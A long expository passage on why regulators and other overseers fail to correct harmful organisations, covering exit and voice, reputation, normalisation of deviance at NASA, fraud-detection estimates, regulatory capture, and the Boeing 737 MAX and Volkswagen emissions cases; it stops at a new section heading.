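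Leaving and complaining can work against each other, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway performed badly despite competition from trucks. Shippers with the most to lose from delays switched to trucks and stopped pressing for better trains, while public money covered the railway's losses. He called an organisation a "lazy monopoly" if it would rather lose its most demanding customers than improve. A little competition helps such an organisation by drawing those customers away.

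Suppose a water company serves 5,000 households, and 100 of them test their tap water and write nearly all the complaint letters. If those 100 give up and drill their own wells, the company loses 2% of its revenue and almost all of its critics, while the other 4,900 households keep drinking the water.

Exit can still correct an organisation if enough people leave to hurt it, but if everyone leaves at once, the organisation may collapse before it can fix anything. Hirschman therefore thought a mixture of alert and inert customers was best. The alert ones show managers that something is wrong by leaving, and the inert ones keep paying while managers fix it. Loyalty also helps, because people attached to an organisation are more inclined to stay and complain.

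The town below the pigment plant could lose its critics in the same way. Families who can afford to move will leave first, and they are likely to include the doctor who noticed the kidney disease and the lawyer who might have sued. Unlike the departing water customers, they do not reduce the company's sales by leaving.

### Reputation without punishment

Reputation can discipline a company even if nobody wants to punish it. Suppose the pigment company also sells to toymakers, who need lead-free pigment. Purifying it costs $300 a tonne. Without purification, one tonne in ten would contain lead, and each bad tonne would cost a toymaker $4,000 in recalls. Toymakers who learn that the company has stopped purifying will offer $400 less per tonne to cover the expected cost of recalls, whether or not they disapprove. Stopping would therefore leave the company $100 a tonne worse off.

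However, the company keeps the $300 until the toymakers find out. If they never trust it again, it is then $100 a tonne worse off every year. At an interest rate of 10% and with constant sales, cheating pays if the toymakers take more than about three years to find out. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the general condition in 1981. A firm keeps its promises when the future profit from being trusted is worth more than the gain from cheating now.

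The same reasoning applies to workers, who want higher pay for a dangerous job, and to lenders, who charge more interest when they doubt the accounts. In each case, the worse terms reflect

q × L,

where q is the chance that the company's conduct will hurt the person dealing with it and L is what that person would lose.

This product does not include harm to outsiders, meaning people who do not buy from, work for, lend to or invest in the organisation. If the plant pours solvent into the river, the toymaker still receives the same pigment. Her L is zero, so she has no reason to pay less, however many people fall ill.

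Pollution can also matter indirectly to customers and lenders. A toymaker may suspect that managers who lie about the river also lie about lead in the pigment. A bank may worry that lawsuits will leave the company unable to repay its loan, but that worry depends on the strength of the courts, so it cannot make up for their weakness. Some customers will also pay more for pigment from a clean plant, though they do so because they care about strangers rather than because they fear being cheated.

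Companies can also repair their reputations without repairing the harm they caused. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found that companies do more to rebuild their reputations after serious environmental, labour or consumer-safety violations, but that these efforts typically do not benefit the people affected.

### Four conditions

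For dependence to correct an organisation, someone who supplies what it needs has to know about the harm and care about it. That party also needs an alternative, such as another supplier or another job, for its threat to leave to be credible. The carmaker is large enough to matter alone, but a smaller party, such as a single toy shop, has to be able to act with others.

If the four conditions are independent and each has a two-thirds chance of holding, there is about a 20% chance that all of them hold, which is the chance the owner gave to losing the engineers. If the company then hides its test results, halving the chance that the engineers know, the chance that all four conditions hold drops to about 10%, even though the engineers' skills are just as scarce.

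The conditions suggest that a plant's need for local workers would protect the town if those workers drink the town's water, know what is in it, can find other work and have a union. They would then care about the water, and the owner would have to listen to them. The dependence view therefore predicts that if two plants have the same discharge and equally visible harm, the one whose irreplaceable workers live downstream will clean up sooner than the one whose workers live upstream. If the first plant does not clean up sooner, the view has failed in that case.

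### When the others need the company more

Workers and towns also depend on the company, often more than it depends on them. The plant can replace a packer in a week, but a 55-year-old packer with a mortgage may never find another job at the same wage. Under Emerson's equation, the company therefore has power over him, just as the scarce engineers have power over the company. The town needs the plant's taxes, and local shops need its workers' wages. Even a large customer can depend on its supplier. General Motors was the main buyer of Fisher Body's car bodies, but Davis and Cobb point out that it could not readily get them in volume anywhere else. A customer like that will hesitate to do anything that might close its supplier.

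A defender of the dependence view can answer that mutual need still leaves both sides with power. General Motors could influence Fisher Body without ruining it, because voice backed by a possible future exit may be enough. The packers can form a coalition, since the plant can replace one of them in a week but not all four hundred.

The reply is fair when the workers want the same thing as the people downstream. But the engineers, who could leave most easily, may take jobs elsewhere, and the packers who stay have the most to lose if the plant closes. A union strong enough to win them higher wages may still oppose the $100 million clean-up, because the job losses would fall on its members and the people who get sick live in another town.

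## The view that overseers fail mainly because they cannot see

Capture and dependence concern what people do once they know about a harm. The third explanation is that overseers usually do not know, or find out too late, and that the organisation is often just as ignorant. Rare accidents, complicated technology and a shortage of inspectors can produce this ignorance even if no one dominates anyone else. If this explanation is right, a two-person dry-cleaning shop and a large chemical company should escape correction about equally often when their harm is equally hard to see.

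### How NASA came to accept the damage

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past two rubber seals called O-rings. Investigators soon learned that NASA had known about O-ring damage for years, and that on the night before the launch engineers had objected to it. The press concluded that managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

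The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued from the engineering records that the managers had followed the rules, and that following them led to the disaster. She restates the argument in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024). Engineers designed the booster expecting no damage to its O-rings. When a shuttle returned with O-ring damage in 1981, they analysed it, made a repair and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight showed no damage, so the repair seemed to have worked. From then on, engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Tests suggested that the second ring would hold if the first failed, so they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

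Even a strong signal could become weak in this way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a launch in January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights, in which the joint nearly failed because hot gas burned past the first ring and reached the second. But engineers reasoned that the second ring was undamaged, that the erosion of the first was within their experience, and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again.

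A year later, on the eve of the Challenger launch, the forecast was colder still, and 34 people in three states discussed it by telephone for two hours. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the limit they recommended. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without their engineers. According to Vaughan, many people at the other two sites agreed with the engineers and were preparing to cancel the launch, but neither group spoke up, so neither learned that the other agreed.

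When a signal is weak, the outcome often depends on which side has to prove its case. The evening before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers wanted data proving that the cold was dangerous. If they had wanted proof that launching was safe, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam insulation had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a very similar history. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but engineers had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the comparison is not an independent check on her theory. The foam records are still new evidence because they concern a different part of the shuttle and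 mostly different people.

The shuttle is a favourable case for the ignorance view because NASA had strong reasons to want the truth: it lost crews, vehicles and much of its standing. But power and dependence also contributed to the accidents. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that frequent flights would pay for it, which made delays hard to justify. The Thiokol managers who overruled their engineers were dealing with an angry customer, NASA.

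### What a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a fatal accident. How much does a record like that prove? If each trial has a risk r of an accident, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is roughly −r, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is

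r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards. None has a cardiac arrest, but the true risk could still be 3%. Similarly, 300 clean trials are compatible with a risk of 1%. For the shuttle's 24 flights, the bound is about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. A clean record alone could support that figure only after about 300,000 flights.

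The rule also assumes that all trials are alike. No shuttle had ever launched in weather as cold as on 28 January, so n was zero for those conditions.

An organisation can draw the wrong lesson from success because success looks the same whether a precaution was unnecessary or the organisation was lucky. Suppose the pigment plant runs its reactor in batches, each with a 0.1% risk of an explosion. After every 50 batches without an explosion, the managers drop a precaution that seems to do nothing, and the risk doubles.

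| Batches | Risk per batch | Chance of no explosion so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 51–100 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 101–150 | 0.4% | 70% |
| 151–200 | 0.8% | 47% |

The managers have a nearly even chance of reaching 200 clean batches with the plant eight times as dangerous as when they began. They will probably cite all 200 when they propose the next cut. But only the last 50 are evidence about the plant as it now runs, and 50 clean batches are compatible with a risk of 6%.

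### Learning from accidents that almost happened

An organisation that has had one accident, or none, can still learn. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways. The organisation can experience a rare event more richly, for example by studying many aspects of it and hearing from people who interpret it differently. It can also simulate experience by treating near misses and imagined accidents as real ones.

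Near misses give overseers more evidence because they are more common than accidents. The inspector could learn almost nothing from thirty years without an accident about whether her reactor had a one-in-1,000 yearly risk or was ten times safer. But if reactors have 100 near misses for every serious accident, she can expect about three near misses in that time at the more dangerous reactor and probably none at the safer one.

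People can read the same near miss in opposite ways. March and colleagues observed that a pilot who avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it. When the second O-ring held, NASA's engineers took it as evidence that the danger was manageable. Colleagues can also agree on an interpretation that is wrong.

People also have to report near misses, and fear of punishment discourages them. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how American aviation deals with this. Pilots can report an incident confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. If the incident involved a possible violation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may still act against them, but it will not suspend their licences. Relying on such reports complicates the deterrence condition, because a higher penalty F can lower the detection probability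 p when most of the evidence comes from the people who would be penalised. But because the system also removes the names of airlines, the FAA cannot use its reports to find out which airline has a problem.

Good information can also fail to reach overseers. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when they kept the prescribed distance. Their findings did not reach the right people at the FAA until this turbulence had caused several accidents. Tamuz's account mentions no pressure from Boeing or anyone else, and the analysts had no authority to change the rules.

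After a disaster, investigators nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, cite a wide variety of studies in which heeding warnings could have prevented accidents, and add that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun". These warnings may be only weak evidence against the view that overseers fail mainly because they cannot see, since investigators rarely read the files of plants that had no accident. If managers receive 200 warnings a year and only one matters, that one will look obvious afterwards.

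### Why regulators see even less

Regulators usually see less than the organisation does. Suppose four inspectors cover 600 plants, and each visit takes one inspector a week, including the paperwork. If they work 50 weeks a year, they reach each plant once every three years. If a pigment plant breaks its discharge limit on 10 of its 250 working days, each visit has a 4% chance of falling on one of them. On average the inspectors would catch the plant once in 75 years, even if the owner never tried to influence them.

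A regulator with too few staff also has to rely on the company's own experts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff cuts at NASA reduced its oversight of contractors just as it came to depend more on their engineering judgement.

A regulator can also have too much information. American agencies must consider public comments before they finalise a rule. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that participants with enough money can exploit this by submitting so much technical material that others cannot keep up, which she called *information capture*. Suppose the pigment company files 10,000 pages on solvent toxicity, all of them accurate, and a careful reader can get through 100 pages a day. The agency's only toxicologist will need 100 working days. A volunteer from the town who reads only on Saturdays will need almost two years, by which time the agency may have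 made its decision.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. They found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

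The result is weaker evidence against Wagner than it looks. Her argument is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes most of the differences in volume. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its 10,000 pages. Their study shows that businesses were not overwhelming agencies with citations, but it did not measure whether anyone gave up reading.

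### When a failure counts as capture

An agency with four inspectors may make the same lenient decisions as one that takes orders from industry. Moss and Carpenter, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a demanding standard of evidence. Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and took steps that could plausibly have caused it. A claim of capture against the agency whose inspectors visit every three years would fail this last test unless the pigment industry had lobbied to keep their number at four.

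Moss and Carpenter also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government abolished or entirely replaced the regulation. For example, a rule might cost $30 million a year and prevent $80 million of harm if the agency enforced it properly. If industry influence cuts the benefit to $50 million, the rule still has a net benefit of $20 million, so the capture is weak. If influence cuts the benefit to $10 million, the rule has a net cost of $20 million, so the capture is strong.

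### Honest and cultivated ignorance

The ignorance view explains the shuttle and the Boeing 757 reports well. It works less well for organisations that want their overseers to stay ignorant. DuPont reported PFOA under several names and put off studying its effects, and Volkswagen wrote software that made its diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. The overseers in such cases could not see the problem, but their ignorance does not explain much, because the organisation caused it.

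Even when overseers honestly don't know about violations, politics may be the reason. An industry that lobbies for a smaller inspection budget can cause thousands of violations to be missed without influencing a single inspector. Researchers can therefore tell the explanations apart only if they also ask what caused the ignorance.

| Observation | Ignorance view | Dominance view | Dependence view |
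|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer privately receives the missing data | It acts | It still does nothing | The organisation changes if it needs the overseer's approval |
| A weak and a powerful organisation cause equally hidden harm | They escape equally often | The powerful one escapes more often | The one that needs its victims less escapes more often |
| The organisation discovers the harm first | It tells the overseer | It hides the data or disputes it | It tells those it needs only if it expects them to find out |

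A regulator's response to new information is easier to interpret when it receives that information privately. When a newspaper publishes test results, the regulator learns about the harm, but so do voters, customers and lawyers. If the regulator then acts, it may be because it had lacked the information, or because it had known all along and now fears looking idle. Experiments that improve monitoring without publicity can separate these explanations better than scandals can. Even a regulator that still does nothing may not be captured, because it may have the data but no staff free to read it.

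The DuPont case only partly supports this view. Learning what the company had withheld led the EPA to penalise it, but DuPont continued to use PFOA for another eight years.

Researchers can also look at the direction of mistakes. If a company's pollution estimates are honest but noisy, about half should be too high, and eight independent mistakes would all favour the company by luck only 1 time in 256. Yet such a pattern would not prove deceit. NASA's misjudgements about the O-rings nearly all favoured flying, and Vaughan traced them to engineers on a tight schedule who kept comparing each flight with the last, not to a plot.

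## Whether power lowers the chance of being caught and punished

The dominance and ignorance views disagree about whether powerful offenders escape more often than weak ones whose violations are equally hard to see. Researchers have tested this mostly on financial fraud and banking, where records are good. Even those records omit undetected fraud, so researchers cannot directly count how many powerful and weak companies get away with it.

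### Estimating the fraud that nobody found

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) got round this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American auditors. An auditor checks a company's accounts for a fee that the company pays. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. The scandal destroyed Andersen. Its other clients, roughly a fifth of large US public companies, had to find new auditors, who badly wanted to avoid taking on another company like Enron. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for another scandal.

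Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and let p be the detection probability in normal times. Among companies that Andersen did not audit, the share caught is p × f. Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's former clients had committed fraud just as often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share caught among those clients is then simply f, and dividing one share by the other gives

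(p × f) / f = p.

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out. The count includes only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so expecting the scrutiny could not have led any company to behave better.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, give the largest numbers. The published figures imply that, excluding clerical errors, 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, compared with 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a p of about 0.34. Frauds that auditors helped to expose give a p of 0.29. Combining the two gives the best estimate, one third, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

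The last step uses p to estimate the total amount of fraud. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud (misleading investors about something important) that somebody later caught. If that is a third of the total, about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%.

Errors in the two assumptions would bias the estimate in opposite directions. If the new auditors missed some fraud, the true p is below one third and there was even more fraud. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the true p is above one third. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures from 1998 to 2000 for signs of such dishonesty and found none. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

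Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The sample contains only 21 frauds that auditors helped to expose, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. The 10% figure also applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to every kind of securities fraud. The rate for securities fraud was 0.47, which would lower the estimate to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues think 0.47 is too high, because a new auditor would not notice, for example, a price-fixing deal that the company had hidden from its shareholders. "Fraud" here also means alleged fraud, since the companies settled without a verdict on anyone's intent.

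Even with these doubts, the estimate lets us put a number on the deterrence condition. At p = 1/3, a penalty has to exceed three times the gain to deter. That estimate is for fraud against investors, who have lawyers, analysts and a share price to alert them. People downstream of a pigment plant have none of these, so pollution there may be even less likely to be caught.

Dyck and colleagues then repeated the analysis for smaller public companies, with assets below $750 million. If larger companies have more power and use it to hide fraud, the smaller companies should have been easier to catch.

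| Measure of misconduct | Detection rate, large companies | Detection rate, smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The restatements and SEC releases slightly support the dominance view, but Dyck and colleagues regard the figures for large and small companies as very similar. The lawsuits show a larger difference in the opposite direction. The researchers' explanation is that a large company has plenty of money to pay the lawyers who sue it, while a fraud at a small company may not be worth their time. This fits the objection that power attracts scrutiny, at least when those investigating take a share of the proceeds.

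Size is a crude measure of power. A large retailer without political connections may have less influence over the SEC than a much smaller company with a former senator on its board.

### Lobbyists and former politicians

Lobbying is closer to what the dominance view describes. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied the federal government evaded detection for 117 days longer on average than companies that did not, and were 38% less likely to be detected by regulators.

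Yu and Yu's 2008 draft covers 205 frauds. The average fraud lasted 711 days at companies that lobbied and 594 days at the rest. This difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.10, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance). Adjusting for company size, industry and the ratio of market value to book value increased the difference to about 300 days and made it significant. Companies also spent more on lobbying while committing fraud, about $2.1 million a year compared with $1.6 million in their other years.

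Yu and Yu estimate that for a company spending $2 million a year on lobbying, a 90-day delay in the discovery of its fraud was worth $36.5 million, because its share price fell later. Insiders at fraudulent companies that lobbied also sold about four times as many shares during the fraud as insiders at those that didn't. Yu and Yu do not say that companies lobby to hide fraud, and most presumably lobby about taxes, tariffs and contracts.

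The study includes only frauds that somebody caught, so lobbying could lengthen the average time to detection even if it made companies more likely to be caught. In a hypothetical case, 100 fraudulent companies lobby and 100 do not. Overseers catch 30 of the non-lobbyists, after 600 days on average, and never catch the other 70. In this case lobbying makes companies conspicuous, so overseers catch 30 lobbyists after 600 days on average and another 20, whose frauds are better hidden, after 900 days. The lobbyists who are caught evade detection for 720 days on average, 120 days longer than the non-lobbyists who are caught, even though overseers catch 20 more of them.

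The 117-day figure could also be too low, because if lobbying hides some frauds for good, those frauds never enter the sample. Yu and Yu acknowledge that they cannot test directly whether lobbying changes the chance of detection. They expect the problem to be smaller for large companies, which face more scrutiny, but Dyck and colleagues' later estimate implies that even large companies get away with most of their frauds.

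The 38% figure has a similar problem because it compares shares of detected frauds. Regulators were first to detect 12% of the frauds at lobbying companies and 19% of those at other companies. The share at lobbying companies would also be lower if journalists paid more attention to those companies and found the frauds before regulators did. The samples are small, too. The draft's percentages imply about 8 of 68 cases at lobbying companies and 26 of 137 at the others, so the difference would have disappeared if regulators had been first to detect five more of the frauds at lobbying companies.

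Companies also choose whether to lobby, and those that do tend to be large, complicated and heavily regulated. Fraud in a complicated business probably takes longer to find, regardless of whom the company knows in Congress. Comparing the same company's fraudulent and honest years controls for its permanent traits, but not for changes that happen alongside the fraud. For example, a company in trouble may falsify its accounts and ask the government for help in the same year.

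*Former members of the U.S. Congress and fraud enforcement* (2018) reports that frauds at companies with former members of Congress on their boards stayed undetected longer, and that these companies paid lower penalties when caught. After shareholders sued such a company for fraud, the SEC was also less likely to issue an enforcement release against it. These results held after allowing for lobbying and campaign contributions.

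Of these findings, the one about SEC releases best separates the effect of a company's power from the effect of the regulator's ignorance. Once shareholders have sued, the allegation is public, so the SEC can hardly have missed it. But companies choose their directors, and the kind of company that recruits a former congressman may commit milder frauds or hire better lawyers. To rule this out, a researcher would need overseers who differ in their ties to an organisation and who take turns examining it for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

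### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking provides something close to this. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, and after a 1994 law the two began taking turns examining it, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used confidential ratings from 1996 to 2010 to compare the two supervisors at the same bank. Because the turns followed the calendar, a bank in trouble could not pick the gentler examiner.

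Federal supervisors were tougher than state supervisors. They made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe them as downgrading almost twice as often. State supervisors partly reversed this by making 55% of the upgrades. Banks responded to the difference by reporting more bad loans and holding more capital while a federal supervisor was in charge.

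Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for why state regulators were more lenient than federal ones. One was concern for the local economy, since a harsh rating can lead a bank to close or sell itself to an outsider. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider where local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the largest effect they found. Another was a lack of resources. The gap was about 10% wider where a state's spending on training examiners was one standard deviation lower, and states with fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient.

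The third possible explanation was corruption, including the *revolving door*, in which officials go easy on an industry that may later hire them. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for it. Convictions of officials for corruption did not predict leniency, and states whose examiners more often moved into private finance were tougher.

Agarwal and colleagues treat moves into private finance as a sign of examiners' skill when they test the resources explanation, and of the revolving door when they test for corruption. This makes the evidence on the revolving door less clear than it looks. If skilled examiners are both tougher and easier to hire, their toughness could mask some leniency by colleagues who are hoping for a job.

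More importantly, ruling out corruption does not rule out power. A supervisor who goes easy on a bank because the county depends on it is under the kind of pressure Lindblom described, which is also a form of dominance. State supervisors were also about 30% more lenient towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. Large banks pay the states higher fees, employ more local people and are harder to understand, so this result fits all three explanations.

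The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected strongly to a draft in March 2012, arguing that the researchers did not understand how examinations work. It said state and federal examiners talk to each other throughout, often work side by side, and settle the rating together in a joint examination, so nobody can attribute it to just one of them. CSBS also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be right, because examiners use judgement and a local supervisor may know things a federal one doesn't. It added that the draft had called state supervisors "captured" without evidence.

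The two supervisors do coordinate, but that does not explain the gap between their ratings. Conferring before every rating should bring the ratings closer together, which makes a remaining gap more striking. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the harsher ratings are better. Banks that federal supervisors had rated more harshly than state supervisors had were more likely to end up in severe distress, and a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. But state examiners might see the same trouble as federal examiners and hope to resolve it quietly.

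CSBS's sharpest reply was about the largest banks. The study excluded nearly all of them because it left out Federal Reserve member banks with $10 billion or more in assets. The biggest banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008 never faced a formal enforcement action, and their federal supervisors never classed any of them as a "problem" bank. In November 2008 one federal agency was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks because they were running out of cash, yet it rated Citigroup's liquidity only a 3. The head of the agency explained that the rating took into account the expected effect of the rescue. State supervisors had an interest in pointing to other supervisors' failures, but the example is a good one. Federal supervisors seem to have found it much harder to be tough on a bank that the whole economy needed than on small-town banks.

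### Fines and the size of the firm

The dominance view has less support in pollution cases. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, examined the fines, damages and clean-up costs that companies paid for breaking environmental laws. They found no significant relation between these penalties and firm size, and concluded that large companies do not get unusually small penalties.

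The study could also explain very little of why some penalties were bigger than others. With so much unexplained variation, it could easily have missed a moderate discount for large firms. It also covers only companies that had already been caught, so it can't show whether large polluters get caught less often.

Equal penalties also don't always mean equal treatment. Suppose two plants each pay $2 million for dumping the same solvent, but the larger one dumped ten times as much and saved $10 million, while the smaller one saved $1 million. The smaller plant lost $1 million by polluting, while the larger one gained $8 million. If large firms tend to commit larger violations, a flat relation between firm size and penalty would suggest leniency towards them. If their violations are no larger, Lott and colleagues' result is evidence against the dominance view.

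### Boeing: an overseer that borrowed its eyes

Official investigations of Boeing and Volkswagen show what went on inside the regulators' offices, which statistics of this kind can't. The two cases are useful to compare because both companies deceived a regulator about a piece of software.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and airline pilots had not been told that it existed.

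The FAA certifies new aircraft, but American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Around 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

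As the ignorance view holds, the FAA did not know, but it had left much of the checking to people paid by Boeing. It did so partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to certify a modern airliner alone, and partly because Congress, encouraged by the industry, had wanted it to delegate more. Ignorance and power are hard to separate here because each helped produce the other.

After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. If ignorance had been the only problem, the FAA should have acted once it had the estimate. In its defence, the estimate covered decades of flying, and officials expected the new software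 within months and thought the reminder would be enough. The committee found better evidence of Boeing's dominance in two disputes over other safety features, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Punishment took much longer. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out the history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. The department had not consulted the victims' families, and a judge later ruled that this broke the law on victims' rights. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

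A breach normally gives prosecutors more leverage. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that summer, but the judge rejected the terms, and by May 2025 the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement let the company choose its own compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he found no legal ground for refusing, although he warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, according to ArcaMax.

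The families lost their appeal in March 2026. The appeals court held that the department had consulted them properly the second time, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. It refused to rehear the case that May, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. By September, a $444.5 million fund was about to begin paying the estates of the dead, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

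Boeing's power may have helped it avoid a conviction, but no public document shows that its importance decided the matter. Boeing is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and it builds military aircraft for the government that was prosecuting it. A felony conviction could have put those contracts at risk, which is the kind of consequence that lowers a penalty cap. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that prosecutors gave a different reason, which was that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. Their fear was reasonable, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted the only individual to stand trial, a former Boeing test pilot. Boeing's lawyer also said that more than 60 families supported the deal. Still, it seems unlikely that a small parts supplier could breach an agreement with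 prosecutors and get a gentler one.

### Volkswagen: a secret that outsiders could test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. American regulators missed this for more than five years because they tested cars in laboratories, where the software kept emissions within the legal limit. There is little sign that Volkswagen's influence helped it avoid detection.

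Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hoped to show that clean diesel worked, so it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The engineers published their results in May 2014, and California and federal regulators began asking questions.

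Volkswagen gave false technical explanations for over a year and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. California's regulator retested the cars after the recall and kept finding high emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. The regulators learned of the problem from independent measurements, but they got an admission only because Volkswagen needed their approval.

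In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Boeing's original criminal penalty was $243.6 million. Volkswagen was a foreign company and Boeing a national champion, which fits the dominance view, but the evidence against Volkswagen was also much stronger. Its software was in every car, where any engineer could examine it, while the case against Boeing depended on what two employees had known and meant to hide.

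Europe offers a fairer comparison, because the company and the deception were the same. Most of the 11 million cars with the software were in Europe. In 2011, three years before the West Virginia results, the European Commission's own research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had failed to follow this up. Volkswagen was one of Germany's largest private employers, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of its voting shares and two seats on its supervisory board.

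European officials therefore had evidence earlier but did little with it, while American officials used later evidence to force a confession. Volkswagen's power probably explains part of this difference, but the evidence and the regulators' powers also differed. The European tests found high emissions from several manufacturers' cars, so they did not implicate one company in particular. The Commission had no authority to fine a carmaker, and national agencies competed for the business of approving new models. The American regulators had their own laboratories and could keep a car off the market. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in June 2018, nearly three years after it had confessed in the United States.

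## Whether customers, investors and workers punish harm to outsiders

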